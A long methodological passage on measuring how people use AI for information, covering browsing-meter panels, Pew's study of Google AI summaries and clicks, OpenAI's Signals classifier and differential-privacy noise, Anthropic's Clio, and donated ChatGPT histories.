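The raw table needs cleaning, mostly because devices load pages that nobody looks at. Pew deleted visits of zero seconds and merged repeat visits to the same address within one second. Comscore, an American audience-measurement company, drops visits shorter than three seconds and tries to filter out bots. Visits to AI assistants need another rule because one ChatGPT conversation can produce many page loads. Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026) used Comscore's data in *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* and treated all loads of the same conversation as one session unless more than an hour passed between them.

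Weighting comes last and works much as it does for surveys. Ipsos supplied Pew with a starting weight for each person, reflecting their chance of selection. Pew adjusted the weights to match the population and trimmed the top and bottom 1% so that no one would count too heavily.

The finished table still doesn't contain the text on the screen, which matters much more for AI than for news articles. A researcher can usually open a news article's address later and read it, but the address of a Google search doesn't show whether an AI summary appeared, and the address of a ChatGPT conversation doesn't include the question or the answer. Meters record even less inside phone apps. Bosch and Revilla knew of no technology that could record what people do within an app, so at best a meter logs that somebody opened ChatGPT and for how long.

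GESIS Surf fixes part of this by saving a copy of each page as it appeared to the participant, which would include any AI summary. More than 1,000 people have used it, but it works only on computers.

### A month of American browsing

Pew bought browsing data for March 2025. Its starting sample was 1,254 members of KnowledgePanel Digital who had answered a pilot survey in November 2023. By March 2025, 1,206 of them still belonged to Ipsos's survey panel, and 1,102 of those were still on the metered sub-panel. Of these, 992 agreed to let Ipsos pass their individual records to clients, and 900 of those were active on the panel at least once during the month. Losing 28% over sixteen months isn't bad for a panel, but the starting sample already excluded everyone who had declined the meter.

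Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) reports that the 900 people made 2,457,176 page visits, including 68,879 different Google searches, of which 12,593, or 18%, produced an AI summary. During the month, 58% of the 900 made at least one search that produced a summary. That is close to the 60% who told Pew in February 2026 that they read AI summaries, but Pew conducted that survey almost a year later and asked about reading summaries rather than getting them in search results.

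A later paper on the same data, *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026), counts 91,121 visits to Google's results pages by 647 panel members. So 253 of the 900 people behind the 58% figure apparently did not use Google in a tracked browser all month. A few may prefer Bing, but it's hard to believe that more than a quarter of these internet users went a month without googling anything. Many of them must have searched in an app or on a device without the meter. Roughly four in five of the 647 saw an AI summary, which is probably the better estimate of monthly reach among people who search Google.

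The 647 people averaged about 141 visits to results pages in the month. If 18% of those pages had an AI summary, each person encountered about 25 summaries on average, a little under one a day. Heavy searchers pull the average up, so the typical person encountered fewer. The median summary was 67 words long.

Summaries appeared for 8% of searches of one or two words and 53% of those with ten words or more. They appeared for 60% of searches that began with a question word such as "who" or "why". About 5% of the sources that the summaries cited were news sites, much the same as for ordinary results.

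To find out what people did after a search, Pew looked at the next address in each person's record.

| Next action | With an AI summary | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked an ordinary result | 8% | 15% |
| Clicked a source cited in the summary | 1% | n/a |
| Left the browser | 26% | 16% |
| Searched again or went to some other site | about two-thirds | about two-thirds |

The 1% figure for clicks inside the summary is approximate. If a page appeared both in the summary and among the ordinary results, Pew credited the click to the summary, which raises the figure. But Pew collected only the first three cited sources, so it missed clicks on any others. Pew also counted anyone away for five seconds or more as having left the browser, so someone who paused to answer a text message counts as having finished.

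### Searches run a second time

Pew's record had no page text, so Pew could not tell directly which searches had produced a summary. In April it paid a third-party service to rerun all 68,879 searches and save the first page of results, one to seven weeks after the panel members had searched. It then treated these results as the ones panel members had seen in March.

The two pages can differ. Google changes its results constantly, and may give different ones to a scraping service than to a person in Ohio with a long search history. Some searches that produced a summary in April had none in March, and the reverse. Suppose one in five of the searches that Pew classed as having a summary had none when the person ran them, and 5% of the others did have one. If *x* and *y* are the true click rates with and without a summary, then

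0.80*x* + 0.20*y* = 8

0.05*x* + 0.95*y* = 15

which gives about 6% for *x* and 15.5% for *y*. The proportions are invented, but the direction is general. Mixing up two groups at random makes them look more alike, so the real difference in clicks was probably larger than the one Pew published.

The 18% and 58% figures have no similar safeguard. Both are too high if Google showed summaries more often in April than in March.

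Re-running the searches also affects the measured click rates. Pew recognised a click by matching the next page in the record to a link on the April results page. If the link had dropped off the first page, Pew would have recorded the person as leaving Google for an unrelated site. This probably made clicks look rarer on every kind of search. Shi and colleagues found that 31.1% of Google queries led to an outside website, about twice Pew's 15% for pages without a summary. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, because Shi and colleagues studied only computers and identified clicks from the referrer, which a browser sends to tell a site what page the visitor came from. Still, the ratio between Pew's two click rates seems more reliable than either rate alone.

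### Did the summaries cause the missing clicks?

Google has long maintained that AI Overviews don't take clicks away from websites, as Thubron notes in *Google's AI Overviews cut link clicks by almost 50%*. Pew's two click rates can't settle whether they do, because Google chooses which searches get summaries. Someone who types "how many ounces in a pound" wants one number and might not have clicked on anything even without a summary. If Google puts summaries mainly on searches like that, the 8% click rate would reflect the kind of search rather than the effect of the summary.

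Chapekis and colleagues tested part of this argument with a statistical model that controlled for the length of the search, whether it began with a question word, whether it had both a noun and a verb, and each person's tendency to click. That tendency varied so widely that someone only moderately more click-prone than average had about five times the average odds of clicking. After these adjustments, the odds of a click were still roughly half as high when a summary was present, though the gap narrowed a little for longer searches.

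The model, however, accounts only for the form of a search, and "capital of Peru" and "hotels in Peru" have much the same form. The researchers say their data can't show cause and effect, which an experiment can. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) cites a randomised field experiment in which AI Overviews cut clicks on ordinary results by 38% and raised the number of searches without any click by 33%. The fall from 15% to 8% in Pew's data is a drop of 47%. The experiment suggests that the summaries caused most of that drop, and that the kind of search explains some of the rest.

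So Google is very likely wrong about individual searches. Its position could still hold for the web as a whole if summaries led people to search more often, but Pew's data do not show whether they do.

A missing click is also weak evidence that someone got their information from the summary. Some people found what they needed there, but others gave up or were only checking a spelling. In the experiment, people were no more satisfied with their searches when they got summaries, so it would be a mistake to count every page without a click as a question answered by AI.

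All of these figures describe early 2025. By August 2026, far more Americans told Pew they often come across AI summaries than had a year earlier, so the 18% is probably well out of date. Newer metered studies exist, but they track assistants.

### Assistants on home computers

Pew Research Center found that 13% of the 900 panelists visited an AI tool's website in March 2025, as did 20% of those under 30. In an August 2024 survey, a third of adults said they had used a chatbot at some point. The survey figure is higher partly because it covers any past use rather than a single month. Part of the difference must also come from app use, because Pew's browsing data covered only web browsers.

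Comscore has a much larger panel of US households, which let it record what they do on their computers in return for free software and similar perks. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (Blank, Schubert and Zhang, 2026) followed more than 200,000 of these households from 2021 to 2024. The share that had ever opened ChatGPT on a home computer rose from 9.3% at the end of 2023 to 16.3% a year later. ChatGPT's share of all browsing time rose proportionally faster, from 0.14% to 0.40%, but was still far below the roughly 14% that google.com had in 2021.

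People aged 45 to 54 headed 39% of these households, compared with 18% of American households with internet access, and middle-income households were underrepresented. The researchers weighted the sample by age and income to correct for this. They excluded computers labelled as belonging to an employer and had no data from phones, so they regard their figures as lower bounds. The figures also count households, so a family of five counts as using ChatGPT if one member does.

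Blank and colleagues also have evidence that counting minutes understates AI's role. After households started using ChatGPT, they spent less time on sites it can replace, such as search and news, and more on leisure. The team estimates that ChatGPT roughly doubled the efficiency of tasks such as job hunting and research.

Shi and colleagues analyze Comscore data up to July 2025. They find that ChatGPT reached 4.6% of active households in October 2024 and later peaked near 7.9%. The October figure is less than a third of the 16.3% that Blank and colleagues report for almost the same date, mainly because it covers one month and theirs covers two years.

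Only about 49% of the same households used Google on a home computer each month. Few American households with a working computer can have gone a month without Google, so roughly half must have used it only on other devices, most likely phones. A survey by Simon and colleagues in June 2025 found that 36% of Americans used some generative AI every week. In the panel, fewer than 8% of households used ChatGPT on a home computer in a month. Survey respondents may exaggerate their use, but phones and work computers surely account for most of this gap.

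Over the ten months, the panel recorded 409,133 ChatGPT sessions and 61.7 million Google queries, or about 150 queries for every session. A session can contain many questions, so the ratio of Google queries to ChatGPT questions was lower. Even so, the figure suggests that assistants had not overtaken search by the middle of 2025, at least on home computers.

Only 5.4% of the ChatGPT sessions led to a visit to an outside website, so a publisher counting arrivals from ChatGPT would miss nearly all the sessions.

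Among 1,008 households in the panel that took up ChatGPT for at least three weeks running, searches on Google, Bing and Yahoo rose at first, but were about 39% below their earlier level after 20 to 30 weeks. Shi and colleagues compared these households with ones that adopted ChatGPT later. This controls for seasonal changes, but not for other changes in people's lives, such as a new course or job, that may coincide with starting to use ChatGPT. In a separate comparison, they used a date that OpenAI chose, 5 February 2025, when people without an account gained access to ChatGPT's web search. They detected no overall change in searching elsewhere, though it fell by 36% among households that had searched little to begin with.

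### Linking assistants with the rest of the web

Comscore's researchers could see that someone had opened ChatGPT but not when they sent each message. *The New Shape of Search* (Iannelli and Ai, 2026) used a panel whose meter also captured every prompt and response on the websites of assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini, though the researchers kept only the times and lengths of the messages. The data cover the United States and Great Britain in February 2026, with a repeat in March.

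A session is a series of one person's searches, page visits and messages, and it ends when 30 minutes pass without activity. In 34.1% of the sessions that included an assistant, averaged over users, the person did nothing else on the web. When the same people searched without using an assistant, 19.5% of their sessions contained only searches. In 52% of assistant sessions, the person had visited another page before sending the first message. It seems that people often turn to an assistant partway through looking into something, whereas they more often search before they start reading.

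In about a third of sessions, the assistant was the only source the meter recorded. In the others, the person also saw ordinary pages, some of them presumably on the same subject. These sessions are harder to count because the record doesn't show which source supplied the fact the person learned.

The 34% also depends heavily on the researchers' choices. The figure was 37.8% when counted by session instead of averaged over users, 46.9% with a 15-minute cut-off, and 29.2% with a 60-minute one. Among people who browsed every day of the month, it was 26.7%. Undercoverage seems to explain this lower figure, since a person who does their other browsing on an unmetered phone will appear to have used only the assistant. But heavy browsers may simply have different habits.

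The differences between countries are even harder to explain. Averaged over users, 50.9% of American sessions contained only the assistant, compared with 20.7% of British sessions. A gap this large seems more likely to come from the make-up of the panel or the way the meter runs than from people's habits.

Iannelli and Ai do not publish the size of the panel or of any group in it, which they call commercially sensitive, so outsiders cannot check their percentages. Both work for Scrunch AI, a private company. The panel members are volunteers, and the data omit messages sent from phone apps. The study leaves out AI summaries because they appear on the search page and have no session of their own, so some of the "search" sessions must also have ended with an AI answer. The finding that assistant sessions are more self-contained held in both countries and both months, so it deserves more trust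 than the percentages.

### What goes wrong, and how often

Bosch and Revilla give the fullest account of these errors. They started from the standard classification for surveys, which separates errors in who is measured from errors in what is measured, and worked out what could cause each error when a meter replaces the questionnaire. They then checked their list against a project on political polarisation that used Netquest's volunteer panels in several countries.

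Undercoverage was the largest problem. The researchers asked participants which devices and browsers they used and compared the answers with where the meter was running. The share of participants with at least one device or browser without the meter ranged from 80.5% in Spain to 85.7% in Portugal. The researchers estimated that this made measured average time online about 14% too low, and they thought the real error was probably larger. *Uncovering digital trace data biases* (Bosch Jover, Sturgis and colleagues, 2025) used data from Spain, Portugal and Italy and again found more than 70% of participants affected. Undercoverage depended mostly on the number and type of devices a person had and less on personal characteristics, so weighting by age and education is unlikely to correct the error.

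An empty record is also hard to interpret. A person whose data contain no visits to ChatGPT may never use it, or may use it only in the app. Researchers usually have to enter a zero or discard the person, and either choice can be wrong. In the Spanish panel, about 26% of participants had no recorded visit to the broadcaster RTVE only because the meter had missed their visits.

Other errors push the numbers up. People in Netquest's Spanish panel shared, at least to some degree, more than 60% of desktop computers and 40% of laptops, compared with 9% of smartphones. A panel would record a child's homework questions on the family computer as a parent's. An AI agent that opens pages in someone's browser could also add visits the person never made.

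People can hide browsing from a meter by pausing it or by using a private window, which the meter could not record for 6% to 14% of the participants. Questions about health or money seem the most likely to go unrecorded, and people may well prefer to ask an assistant about these. Bosch and Revilla cite early evidence that people mostly don't behave differently when they know software is recording them.

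The results also depend on what researchers choose to count. To measure exposure to online news, Bosch and Revilla had to decide which sites to include, how long a visit had to last and how many days to cover. The reasonable combinations of these choices produced 3,573 versions of the measure, which correlated with one another at only 0.40 to 0.51 on average. Measuring exposure to AI adds more choices, such as whether to count a visit to a Google page with an AI summary as a visit to AI.

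### A worked example

Undercoverage is more serious for AI than for most things people do online, because it affects assistants and search engines unequally. Suppose a group of people makes 100 look-ups, 20 with an assistant and 80 with a search engine. They make 70% of the assistant look-ups in the assistant's phone app and 40% of the searches in a phone browser. The rest happen on a laptop.

| | Laptop | Phone browser | Phone app | All |
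|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 6 | 0 | 14 | 20 |
| Search engine | 48 | 32 | 0 | 80 |
| Total | 54 | 32 | 14 | 100 |

A meter that runs only on the laptop records 6 assistant look-ups out of 54, or 11%. The truth is 20%.

Trying to fix this by putting the meter on phones too can make the estimate worse. If the meter covers the phone's browser but not its apps, it records 6 assistant look-ups out of 86, or 7%, because it now captures most of the searches but no more of the assistant's use than before.

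Measured trends can also be wrong. Suppose that a year later the group takes 30 of its 100 look-ups to the assistant, but uses the app for 85% of those 30. The laptop meter records 4.5 assistant look-ups and 42 searches, so the assistant's measured share falls from 11% to 10% even though its actual share has risen from 20% to 30%.

The Leverhulme Centre for Demographic Science, the Oxford institute where Bosch Jover works, suggests encouraging people to install the meter on every device by stressing that the data serve academic research. It also suggests using survey answers to correct for what the meter misses. In the example, the laptop has 30% of the assistant look-ups and 60% of the searches, so the researcher divides the 6 recorded look-ups by 0.3 and the 48 recorded searches by 0.6 to get the correct totals of 20 and 80.

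The estimated share then depends on the 70% figure. Assuming that people use the app for half of their assistant look-ups gives a share of 13%, while assuming 80% gives 27%. Panel members can estimate the app's portion of look-ups in a survey, but they may misremember. The AI companies can measure it directly, because their servers receive every message, whichever device it comes from.

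## Usage data published by AI companies

Each AI company keeps a provider log, the record of conversations on its own servers, so it can measure usage without recruiting a panel or relying on people's memory. For example, it could count how many of yesterday's questions were about the news. But people also tell assistants about private matters such as their illnesses and marriages, so companies publish only statistics that a program has extracted from the conversations, and each company chooses which statistics to publish.

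OpenAI's Signals series has the fullest public documentation. The current edition, *OpenAI Signals v3.0* by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), consists of 24 spreadsheets of percentages and rankings.

### From a private conversation to a percentage

OpenAI starts with a random sample of messages from individual accounts whose holders gave their age as 18 or over. The first edition of Signals, in early 2026, used 100,000 messages a month. The latest edition raised the sample from 300,000 to a million and restated the figures for earlier months, according to *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* (Rijo, 2026), an article for the marketing news site PPC Land.

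A language model strips identifying details from each message, and OpenAI separates the text from the account that sent it. According to OpenAI's *Download data and methodology*, no researcher reads the messages. Another language model classifies them. In the first edition this was GPT-5 mini, which also received up to ten earlier messages from the same conversation, because a message like "and in winter?" is unclear without them.

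OpenAI's documentation for that edition includes the classifier's full instructions. They list 24 labels (23 in the latest edition), each with a definition and a few examples, and the classifier must choose exactly one for the last message. OpenAI groups the labels into seven topics, such as "writing" and "seeking information", and its spreadsheets give only the topics. OpenAI uses separate instructions to sort the same messages into work and non-work, and into asking (seeking information or advice), doing (getting ChatGPT to produce something) and expressing (neither).

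The classifier receives at most 5,000 characters of any message, which could distort the count of summaries if the program keeps only the beginning. When someone pastes in a 2,000-word article (about 12,000 characters) and types "summarise this" underneath, the classifier would then get part of the article without the request.

### Random noise for privacy

Published totals can reveal details of individual messages. If a table broke down 412 messages from a small country by topic, someone who already knew the topics of 411 could find the last by subtraction. OpenAI prevents this by adding a random number to each count before calculating percentages.

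The amount of noise follows a mathematical standard called differential privacy. Take two sets of messages, D and D′, that are identical except that one of them contains an extra message. A noisy calculation M meets the standard if, for any set of possible results S,

P[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) in S] + δ

where δ is a tiny allowance for failure and ε (epsilon) sets how strict the protection is. With ε = 1, no published result can be more than about 2.7 times as likely with the message as without it, apart from that allowance. So an outsider who studies the figures learns very little about whether any particular message was there. OpenAI used ε = 2 in the first edition, which allows a factor of about 7.4. Rijo reports that it now uses 1 for July to September 2026 and a looser setting for earlier months.

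The noise has to be larger when one message affects more tables. In the first edition, a message could count in up to 21 tables with a weight of up to 1.5 in each, so OpenAI scaled the noise to a maximum effect of 1.5 × √21, or 6.87. With those settings, the formula gives noise of at most a few dozen messages in a topic with 20,000 or more. The noise matters more in small countries, and the latest edition leaves out any cell with 100 or fewer weighted messages.

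Privacy is a poor reason not to publish a worldwide news figure. If 2% of a million messages were about news, the count would be 20,000, and adding or subtracting a hundred messages to protect privacy would hardly change it.

### What people ask ChatGPT for

Practical guidance was the largest topic in ChatGPT messages in September 2026, at 28.1%, while writing had fallen to 21.4% (Rijo, 2026, *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*). About one message in five seeks information, roughly the same share as writing (Southern, 2026, *ChatGPT Data*). Practical guidance and seeking information together make up about half of all messages.

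Signals reports asking separately for work and non-work messages, so the overall share takes a small calculation:

asking = 0.322 × (asking among work messages) + 0.678 × (asking among non-work messages)

The two kinds of message are weighted by their shares of the September total. In OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), published in August, asking was still the largest category outside work. The last overall figures come from the 2025 study that first used these classifiers. Sherwood News gives asking's share as 49% for the whole period the study covered, and Search Engine Journal gives 51.6% for the study's latest data. The share is probably still near half.

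Changes in these shares are easy to misread because each share depends on all the others. Technical help, which includes coding, fell from 13.5% of messages in July 2024 to 4.6% in September 2026. Many programmers have presumably moved to dedicated tools such as Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which Signals leaves out. If only the number of technical help messages had changed, every other topic's share would have grown by a factor of 95.4 ÷ 86.5, or 1.10. Practical guidance would have risen from 26.1% to 28.8%, slightly more than its actual rise to 28.1%. Its larger share is therefore not evidence that people ask for more practical guidance.

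The sampling method also affects the result. The 2025 study picked conversations at random and then took one message from each, whereas Signals picks messages directly. If one person asks a single question about a museum's opening hours and another exchanges 19 messages with ChatGPT in a role-playing game, look-ups make up half of this use when sampled by conversation but 5% when sampled by message. This may partly explain why information seeking has grown less in the new series than in the old one. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Study* reported a rise from 14% to 24% in one year.

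Sampling by conversation would be better for counting separate occasions of use, since a long exchange on one subject counts once. Neither method represents the average person well, because heavy users send most of the messages. In September, people aged 18 to 24 sent 30.6% of messages and those aged 65 and over sent 2.7%. OpenAI doesn't weight the sample to match any population, as a survey organisation would.

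### What the categories hide

The "Seeking information" topic covers only some of the requests for information that people make to ChatGPT. It is limited to specific facts, products and recipes, and the examples in OpenAI's instructions to the classifier show that many other requests for information are assigned to other topics. The 2025 study said the topic "appears to be a very close substitute for web search", according to The Nightly's *ChatGPT’s most searched*.

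| Request in OpenAI's examples | Topic |
|---|---|
| What conflicts are under way in the Middle East | Seeking information |
| What regenerative agriculture is | Seeking information |
| The causes of the French Revolution | Practical guidance |
| Tips for reducing stress | Practical guidance |
| A summary of the Book of Matthew | Writing |
| What a sign in a photo says | Multimedia |
| How inheritance works in the Java programming language | Technical help |
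| What to do about an angry wife | Self-expression |

Every row in the table is a request for information under the definition used here, so counting only "seeking information" gives too low a figure. Adding "practical guidance" captures more of these requests, but it also includes others, such as brainstorming names for a coffee shop. "Asking" is a better approximation because it cuts across topics, though it leaves out most requests for summaries, which the classifier would probably label "doing".

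News cannot be separated from other information in the published figures. The label "specific_info" covers current events, historical events, famous people and general facts, so a question about this morning's election result is counted with one about Marie Curie. Walker (2025) noted in *OpenAI Released Great ChatGPT Data With Terrible Charts* that this was the largest single label in the 2025 study. Signals merges the label with products and recipes. Some news questions also fall outside it, since a request to explain why a court blocked a tariff could easily count as tutoring. The published figures are compatible with a news share of 1% or of 10%.

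The health label has a similar problem because it also covers fitness and beauty. A question about shaping eyebrows, one of its examples, would get the same label as a patient's question about the side effects of chemotherapy.

OpenAI has analyzed some kinds of ChatGPT use in more detail. Its *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) uses a classifier with 53 categories to show that people try more kinds of task over time. Fierce Healthcare's *40M people use ChatGPT to get answers to healthcare questions, OpenAI says* describes a separate analysis in which the company found that seven in ten healthcare conversations happen outside normal clinic hours. To count news use, OpenAI would need to write one more set of classifier instructions.

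### What the sample omits

The biggest omission from Signals is the number of messages, because it gives only shares and rankings. If seeking information stayed at 21% of messages for a year in which people sent twice as many, the number of look-ups would double but the published figure would not change. OpenAI generally shows growth relative to a starting point, such as the number of weekly users in July 2023. It announces total user numbers separately, but without the number of messages, outsiders can't use these shares to calculate how many times people looked something up.

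According to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026), the data exclude company and education accounts, so they understate use at work and in schools. They also exclude users under 18, except those who gave a false age at sign-up. Homework help must be a good part of what minors use ChatGPT for, so tutoring's share would probably be larger if they were included.

OpenAI's usage data also excludes deleted conversations and all messages from people who have deleted their accounts or opted out of letting the company train on their messages. These people may be more likely to ask about private matters, so questions about health, debt or divorce could be more common than the figures suggest, though nobody outside OpenAI can tell by how much.

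Two of the four routes hardly appear in the data. Google's AI summaries are absent. Agents' reports are mostly absent because the unit of data is a user's message, and a morning briefing that arrives unprompted involves no such message.

### Correcting for the classifier's mistakes

Classifiers make mistakes, and mistakes matter most in rare categories. Suppose OpenAI did add a news label. Its accuracy would depend on two rates. Sensitivity is the percentage of real news messages that the classifier labels as news. Specificity is the percentage of all other messages that it correctly leaves alone. If p is the true share of news and q is the share that the classifier flags, then

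q = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

because the flagged messages are the news it caught plus everything else it flagged by mistake. Solving for p gives the correction:

p = (q + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If 200 of 10,000 messages (2%) are about news, a classifier with 90% sensitivity and 97% specificity correctly flags 180 of them and wrongly flags 294 of the other 9,800. The company would then report that 474 messages, or 4.7%, are about news, which is more than double the true share. Only 38% of the flagged messages would be about news. Correcting for the classifier's sensitivity and specificity gives the true share: (0.0474 + 0.97 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.0174 ÷ 0.87 = 2%.

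The uncorrected figure also hides growth. If the true share doubled to 4%, the flagged share would rise only from 4.7% to 6.5%.

The correction needs accurate error rates, which people have to measure by hand. If they checked 1,000 messages that weren't about news and found that the classifier had flagged 30, the estimated specificity would be 97%, give or take about one point. At 98% the formula gives a news share of 3.1%, and at 96% it gives 0.9%. Narrowing that range would require checking more messages by hand, since enlarging the sample of a million messages wouldn't help.

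Reported shares are much more reliable for common categories. With the same error rates, a reported share of 21.4% for writing would correct to 21.1%, and a one-point error in the assumed specificity would change the corrected share by about one point.

OpenAI tested its classifier against human judgement on WildChat, a public collection of conversations that users of another organisation's free chatbot agreed to share. This was sensible because OpenAI's researchers don't read ChatGPT messages. But the error rates measured on WildChat may not hold for ChatGPT, because specificity depends on the content of the 98% of messages that aren't about news. For example, a classifier might rarely mistake computer code for news but often mistake celebrity gossip for it.

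### Anthropic, Microsoft and Google

Alex Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic described a different approach, called Clio, in 2024. Claude, Anthropic's assistant, writes a short description of each conversation that leaves out personal details, and software groups similar descriptions, so Clio needs no fixed list of labels. Claude then names each group. Clio drops groups with too few accounts, and Claude checks the remaining descriptions for anything private. In a test on nearly 20,000 artificial conversations whose topics the researchers knew, Clio reproduced the mix of topics with 94% accuracy.

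Unlike a fixed taxonomy, Clio can find subjects that nobody thought to list. Anthropic used it during the 2024 elections and reported that election-related conversations made up less than 0.5% of use, rising to just over 1% shortly before the American vote. Even a modest error rate can make shares this small unreliable. Clio's groups can also change from one run to the next, which makes trends harder to follow.

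Anthropic's Economic Index, published regularly, uses Clio to study how people use Claude for work. For the first edition, in early 2025, Kunal Handa and colleagues matched about four million conversations to a US government list of occupational tasks. More than a third of the use involved software and similar technical work, so Claude's users are a poor guide to what the public asks. A list of job tasks also has no natural category for questions such as what happened in parliament.

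Kiran Tomlinson and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) classified 200,000 conversations with Bing Copilot, the company's assistant, both by what the user was trying to do and by what the assistant did. When someone asks for help with a jammed printer, for example, the user is trying to operate office equipment and the assistant is teaching. In 40% of the conversations, the two sets of activities had nothing in common. The assistant's side is better for measuring the information people get through AI, because it describes what they received. OpenAI classifies what the user wanted, so it puts a request for an explanation of Java under technical help.

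Google has the largest gap between what it knows and what it publishes. It runs both Gemini and the AI summaries that most people see, but its announcements have mostly given numbers of users. Its public tool Google Trends shows a search term's relative popularity, but not whether an AI summary answered the search. Pew had to rerun its panel's searches to estimate how often AI summaries appeared, a figure Google could look up.

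### How far to trust the companies

OpenAI has disclosed more than it had to, publishing the classifier's instructions and letting anyone reuse the files. Economists from Harvard and Duke also worked on the 2025 study. OpenAI seems very unlikely to have fabricated the data. Selection is a more realistic concern, because OpenAI chooses the categories, the messages to sample, and the timing and headline of the results.

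In the October 2026 release, OpenAI's *ChatGPT's expanding world of work* (2026) presents new data on 165 work activities. Rijo found in the same set of files that the work-related share of messages had fallen from 51.6% to 32.2% since July 2024. The title could still be accurate, because people sent more work messages than before if the total number of messages grew by more than 60% over the period. Growth that large is very likely, given how many users ChatGPT has gained, but the files contain no totals to confirm it.

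OpenAI's August text has a similar slant. It describes AI as "no longer just helping people find answers", although about two-thirds of messages are unrelated to work and asking is the most common kind of those. A company that wants to sell ChatGPT as a tool for getting things done has reason to emphasize doing over asking. It may also have little reason to publish a figure for news use, which could attract attention from media regulators, though there's no evidence that this is why the figure is missing.

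Outsiders can run OpenAI's published classifier instructions on WildChat and measure the errors themselves. They can also compare OpenAI's reported usage shares with the shares in conversations that users donate to researchers. But they can't check how OpenAI drew its sample or how often the classifier is wrong about real ChatGPT messages.

Because the process is automatic, OpenAI could let independent researchers write instructions, such as a careful definition of news. It could then run them on the monthly sample and return the count with noise added, without anyone reading the messages. The researchers would still depend on OpenAI for the sample, but they would choose what to count.

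## Chat histories donated by users

People outside OpenAI can read a sample of ChatGPT conversations only if users hand them over. In data donation, users download their own chat history and give it to researchers, who can read both the questions and the answers and sort them however they like. The main weakness of this method is that most people decline to donate.

### From a download request to a dataset

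Article 15 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. ChatGPT also has an export function that people outside Europe can use. Either way, the user receives a file of the conversations still in the account and uploads it to the researchers' website.

Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Bowling with ChatGPT*, collected the chat histories of 300 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Half lived in the United States and the rest in Germany, Italy, France and Spain. Donors had to give their conversations but could withhold other files, such as uploaded photos, and the researchers didn't take the file with names and phone numbers. The team paid $5 for the conversations, $2 for a questionnaire that every donor filled in, and up to $5 for the optional files.

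In *How People Use ChatGPT* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026), a program on each donor's own computer removed names and email addresses before the upload. The system described in *Participant-Mediated Collection of Sensitive Digital Trace Data* (Zhao, Magu and colleagues, 2026) lets donors choose which platforms, types of data and periods to share.

A donated history contains every question with its answer and date, whereas a browsing meter usually records only that someone opened ChatGPT. The questionnaire adds the donor's age and country. The history also shows the number of conversations, which OpenAI leaves out of its usage statistics. Karnam and colleagues' donors averaged 461 conversations each over about 714 days, or roughly two every three days.

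### What donors asked about

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella have the largest of these collections, with 202,590 conversations from 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. They recruited the donors through Clickworker, a site for small paid online jobs. Using OpenAI's published categories, they classified 22.0% of conversations as seeking information and 28.8% as practical guidance. OpenAI's own figures for September 2026 are about 20% and 28.1%. The match is mildly reassuring, but they ran OpenAI's instructions on an OpenAI model, so they would have repeated many of OpenAI's classification mistakes.

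They also used software to group similar conversations without a fixed list of topics. Current affairs was the second-largest group in Nigeria, with 7.0% of conversations. This is the closest these studies come to measuring the share of conversations about news, and it comes from 243 Nigerians who do paid online work.

The best figure for politics comes from two public collections of conversations, WildChat and LMSYS, which users did not donate in this way. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) finds that 3.3% to 3.9% of these conversations were political. In almost nine-tenths of the political messages, people wanted information or help with writing and documents, and few argued for an opinion.

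Health is a larger subject, but its share depends on the method. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) reanalysed the same 202,590 conversations in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, so the two papers give three estimates of that share for the same people.

| Way of counting health conversations | India | Brazil |
|---|---|---|
| Largest single group of similar health conversations | 8.0% | 9.2% |
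| Health groups, after a second program sorted each message | 7.1% | 11.6% |
| All groups whose labels matched health keywords | 10.1% | 17.3% |

The Brazilian figure nearly doubles from the first row to the last, although nobody's behaviour changed. Among Karnam and colleagues' donors, 10.1% of conversations were about health, 9.4% about finance and 5.7% about mental health, which the researchers counted separately.

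Donated histories also let researchers judge the answers. In the health paper, a language model rated about one in five health conversations as high-risk, for example because ChatGPT had given unsafe advice on doses. When the model also had a profile of what the user had revealed in earlier conversations, the high-risk share rose by 13 to 17 percentage points. No doctor was involved in these ratings, but they address whether the information was safe for the person who got it, which message counts cannot do.

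Reading the conversations also revealed a problem with the categories. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's classifier labeled roughly a fifth of recent conversations "expressing", for users sharing feelings or reflections. When one of the researchers checked a sample by hand, only 35% of the conversations with that label belonged in the category, and the classifier had found 78% of those that did belong. Correcting for both errors gives 20% × 0.35 ÷ 0.78, or about 9%. Many of the mislabeled conversations were requests for information that included a personal story. One user, for instance, listed their symptoms and then asked what a newly prescribed medicine does. A study that relied on the label would miss such questions.

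The researchers compared 449 donors' first three active months with their last three, which separates changes in habits from changes in who uses ChatGPT. The share of "asking" fell by 10.6 percentage points and "expressing" rose by 13.7. Because of the same error, some of the fall in "asking" probably reflects people adding more about themselves to their questions.

### When assistants search the web

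An assistant can answer from what it learned in training or search the web first. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studies this in chat histories donated by 613 people, 310 of them ChatGPT users. The dataset includes the searches the assistants ran and the pages those searches returned.

| Assistant | Donors | Answers that involved a web search | Pages found per search-based answer | Pages cited per search-based answer |
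|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 310 | 6.1% | 28 | 4.0 |
| Grok | 100 | 5.6% | 41 | 0.7 |
| DeepSeek | 101 | 4.8% | 14 | 4.9 |
| Claude | 102 | 2.6% | 17 | 3.5 |

These percentages cover the donors' whole histories, and searching has become more common over time, so current percentages must be higher. Questions about travel led to searches more often than questions about health. Still, about 94% of the ChatGPT answers involved no search, so there was no page for the user to click on or for a publisher to trace.

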